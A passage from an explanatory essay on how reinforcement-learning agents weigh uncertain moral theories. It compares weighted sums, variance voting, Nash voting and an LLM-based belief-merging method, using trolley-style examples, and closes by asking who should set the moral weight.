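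Multiplying deontology's scores by 10 leaves its ranking of the actions the same, but an agent divided evenly between the two theories should now divert only if X is above 11. X ran from 1 to 10 in the experiment, so that agent should never divert. The trained agents' choices changed greatly with the scale. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that neither scale is correct, because the number of people harmed and the degree to which the agent caused the harm have no common unit. The moral weight has the same problem, because a theft and game points have no common unit either.

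Large scores can also let an unlikely theory determine the verdict. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, note that an absolute ban on torture may enter the sum as a negative score ten times the size of the utilitarian one. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in a theory that scores a white lie at −1,000 and 99% credence in a theory that scores it at +5. The weighted total is about −5, so the verdict comes from a theory the agent almost entirely disbelieves, an outcome philosophers call fanatical.

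### What voting changes

Ecoffet and Lehman propose that each theory should have influence in proportion to its credence, whatever its scale. In variance voting, the agent picks the action with the highest

Σ Cᵢ [Qᵢ(s,a) − μᵢ(s)] / σᵢ

where Qᵢ is the action value by theory i, μᵢ is the average over the available actions, and σᵢ measures how widely the theory's values typically spread. Multiplying a theory's scores by 10 also multiplies σᵢ by 10, so the change cancels. In their experiment, the result was the same on both scales.

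Because σᵢ is an average over situations, a theory still has more influence when more is at stake. If each episode were a single trolley choice with X equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10, σ would be 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. An agent evenly divided between the two theories would then divert the trolley when X was above about 6.2.

The other method, Nash voting, gives each theory a budget of votes and trains a voting policy for each theory to compete with the others. In the single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because each policy used its whole budget. When an episode contained two trolley problems, the policies learned to save votes, and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

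In a harder version, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people or do nothing. These options score −1, −2 and −X under utilitarianism, and −4, −1 and 0 under deontology. Diverting is a compromise because neither theory ranks it first but it is tolerable under both. The agent almost never diverted the trolley under Nash voting, but did so under variance voting when its credences in the two theories were similar.

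Variance voting has a different flaw, which is that adding an option neither theory favours can change the decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the first problem, scored at −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, and many decisions changed from diverting to doing nothing. In the single-choice calculation, the added action raises σ to about 140 for utilitarianism but only 4.5 for deontology, so an evenly divided agent would divert only if X were above 32. Nash voting was unaffected. Some such flaw is to be expected, because Arrow's theorem shows that no deterministic voting method can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one theory alone determines the result.

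Choosing a theory at random at each step, with probability equal to its credence, also removes the scaling problem. Averaging a task policy with a moral policy works in the same way. But if a theory with a credence of 0.1% ranked a disastrous action highest at every step, the agent would have a 63% chance of taking that action within 1,000 steps. The method also never picks a compromise that scores 99 under both of two theories if each theory gives a different option 100.

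The problem of the gate returns when a decision takes several steps. In one world, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. With ordinary Q-learning, it often lied and then didn't push, which served neither theory. This happened because Q-learning computed utilitarianism's values as if that theory would also determine the next action. Learning from the action the agent would actually take next almost eliminated this behaviour.

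These experiments used tiny worlds, invented scores and one training run per setting, so they illustrate the methods' properties but don't show how the methods would perform elsewhere. Once the spreads settle, variance voting is still a weighted sum, but a rule sets the weights instead of a person. Each theory's weight is its credence divided by its spread, Cᵢ/σᵢ. A designer could use the same rule to set λ, but would have to give the task reward a credence, which is a problem because a game score is not a theory that could be true.

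Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should also depend on context. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either a patient or a store of insulin. The robot's utilitarian estimate is higher for saving the insulin, but the robot has little time to predict how long the blockade will last, so they reduce utilitarianism's credence for that option alone. With separate credences for each action, the agent can choose an action that every theory ranks below the alternative. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They do not think it is necessarily a fault.

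If the credence in each theory differs between actions, a weighted sum requires the theories to share a zero as well as a unit. For example, utilitarianism scores actions A and B at 10 and 9, and deontology scores them at 2 and 1. If utilitarianism's credence is 10% for A and 50% for B, and deontology has the rest, the totals are 2.8 and 5, so B wins. Subtracting 8 from both utilitarian scores leaves utilitarianism's preferences unchanged, but the totals become 2 and 1, so A wins. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) avoids a single sum by keeping the theories separate and ranking them, with ties allowed.

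### Merging a language model's moral beliefs

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, have a language model supply the judgements. GPT-4o-mini plays five roles in turn: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. In each role it reads a description of the situation and divides a total belief of 1 among the available actions. The method turns the five sets of beliefs into one reward in four steps:

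1. It gives less weight to a role the further its beliefs lie from the others'.
2. It gives more weight to a role that is more undecided.
3. It averages the beliefs using these weights.
4. It combines the average with itself four times by Dempster's rule, part of the Dempster–Shafer theory of uncertain evidence. For beliefs about single actions, the rule multiplies the two sources' beliefs in each action and rescales the results to add up to 1.

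The last step raises each average belief to the fifth power before rescaling. Beliefs of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 92%, 7% and 1%. This counts the same average five times, even though all of it comes from one language model. Agreement among five independent sources might justify such confidence.

The first step gives less weight to roles that disagree with the majority. If four roles agree exactly and one dissents, the dissenter's weight is 1/17, or about 6%, before the second step. A deontological role that is certain an act is wrong can therefore lose weight twice, first for dissenting and then for being certain. The method comes from combining sensor readings, where an outlier may well be faulty, but a lone moral objection may be correct.

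Every role has the same total belief, so none can gain influence by using larger numbers. This solves the scaling problem in its narrow form, but it also means the percentages need not reflect how much is at stake. A role's belief could be 90% whether five people would die or five would get a scratch. How much the stakes count depends on how the language model converts a moral view into a percentage, and nobody sets that conversion openly. The driving prompt also gives the model the primary objective of avoiding collisions, so its moral beliefs already include a trade-off with the task.

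Dubey and colleagues still choose two coefficients by hand. One multiplies the merged reward, and the other penalizes the agent for departing from the policy it learned for the task. The ratio of these coefficients has the same function as λ, so most of the exchange rate remains but is harder to see.

They tested the method on versions of Wu and Lin's milk and driving tasks. In the milk task, the agent treated the babies almost perfectly but did not always take the best route, and a simple hand-written reward did better. The language model sometimes identified a sleeping baby and still recommended walking over it. The merged reward is also never negative, so longer routes earn more of it, which may have contributed to the agent's poorer route choices.

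In the driving task, a hand-written reward of 400 points per rescue produced many rescues but also many collisions and lane changes. The merged reward balanced these goals better, and the car rescued more people than one trained on simulated human feedback. Merging also did better on most goals than voting, averaging or taking the highest belief. The consequentialist role favoured staying in lane and rescued fewer people than the other roles, which is surprising because consequentialism judges actions by their outcomes. The roles may reflect the model's impression of each theory more than the theory itself.

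### Who should set the weight

Vishwanath and colleagues also looked at whose ethics the systems in their review follow. The ethics came from the designer or researcher in four papers, an expert in three, a team of humans and machines in three, the user in two and a cooperating person in two. Most papers gave no source. None of these categories is specifically for the people the agent might harm.

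If users choose the weight, the people who benefit from the task may decide how much harm others must bear. Designers know what a reward point represents, but that gives them no special authority to decide how many points a theft is worth. The public could not sensibly vote on whether λ should be 10, because the effect of that value depends on the reward scale and the temperature. People could instead set a limit, such as one theft in a thousand choices, and leave the designer to find a weight that meets it. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest setting credences by surveying the people affected. Szabo and Modgil caution that such surveys usually describe generic scenarios, which leave out details that should change the answer.

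Even a well-chosen weight cannot make up for information missing from the moral labels. The Jiminy Cricket annotators judged how wrong each act was in itself, so their labels mean "bad in one respect". Knoks and Slavkovik call such a judgement contributory, because it counts towards an overall verdict without settling it. Breaking a promise to a friend is bad in one respect even if you break it to save a drowning child, and you may still owe the friend an apology. The labels do not record the reasons for the act, how strong they are, or whether the alternatives are worse.

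Hendrycks and colleagues also discarded the degree of badness by applying a threshold. With a weight of 10, their agent treats an act that is bad in one respect almost as if someone had judged it wrong overall.
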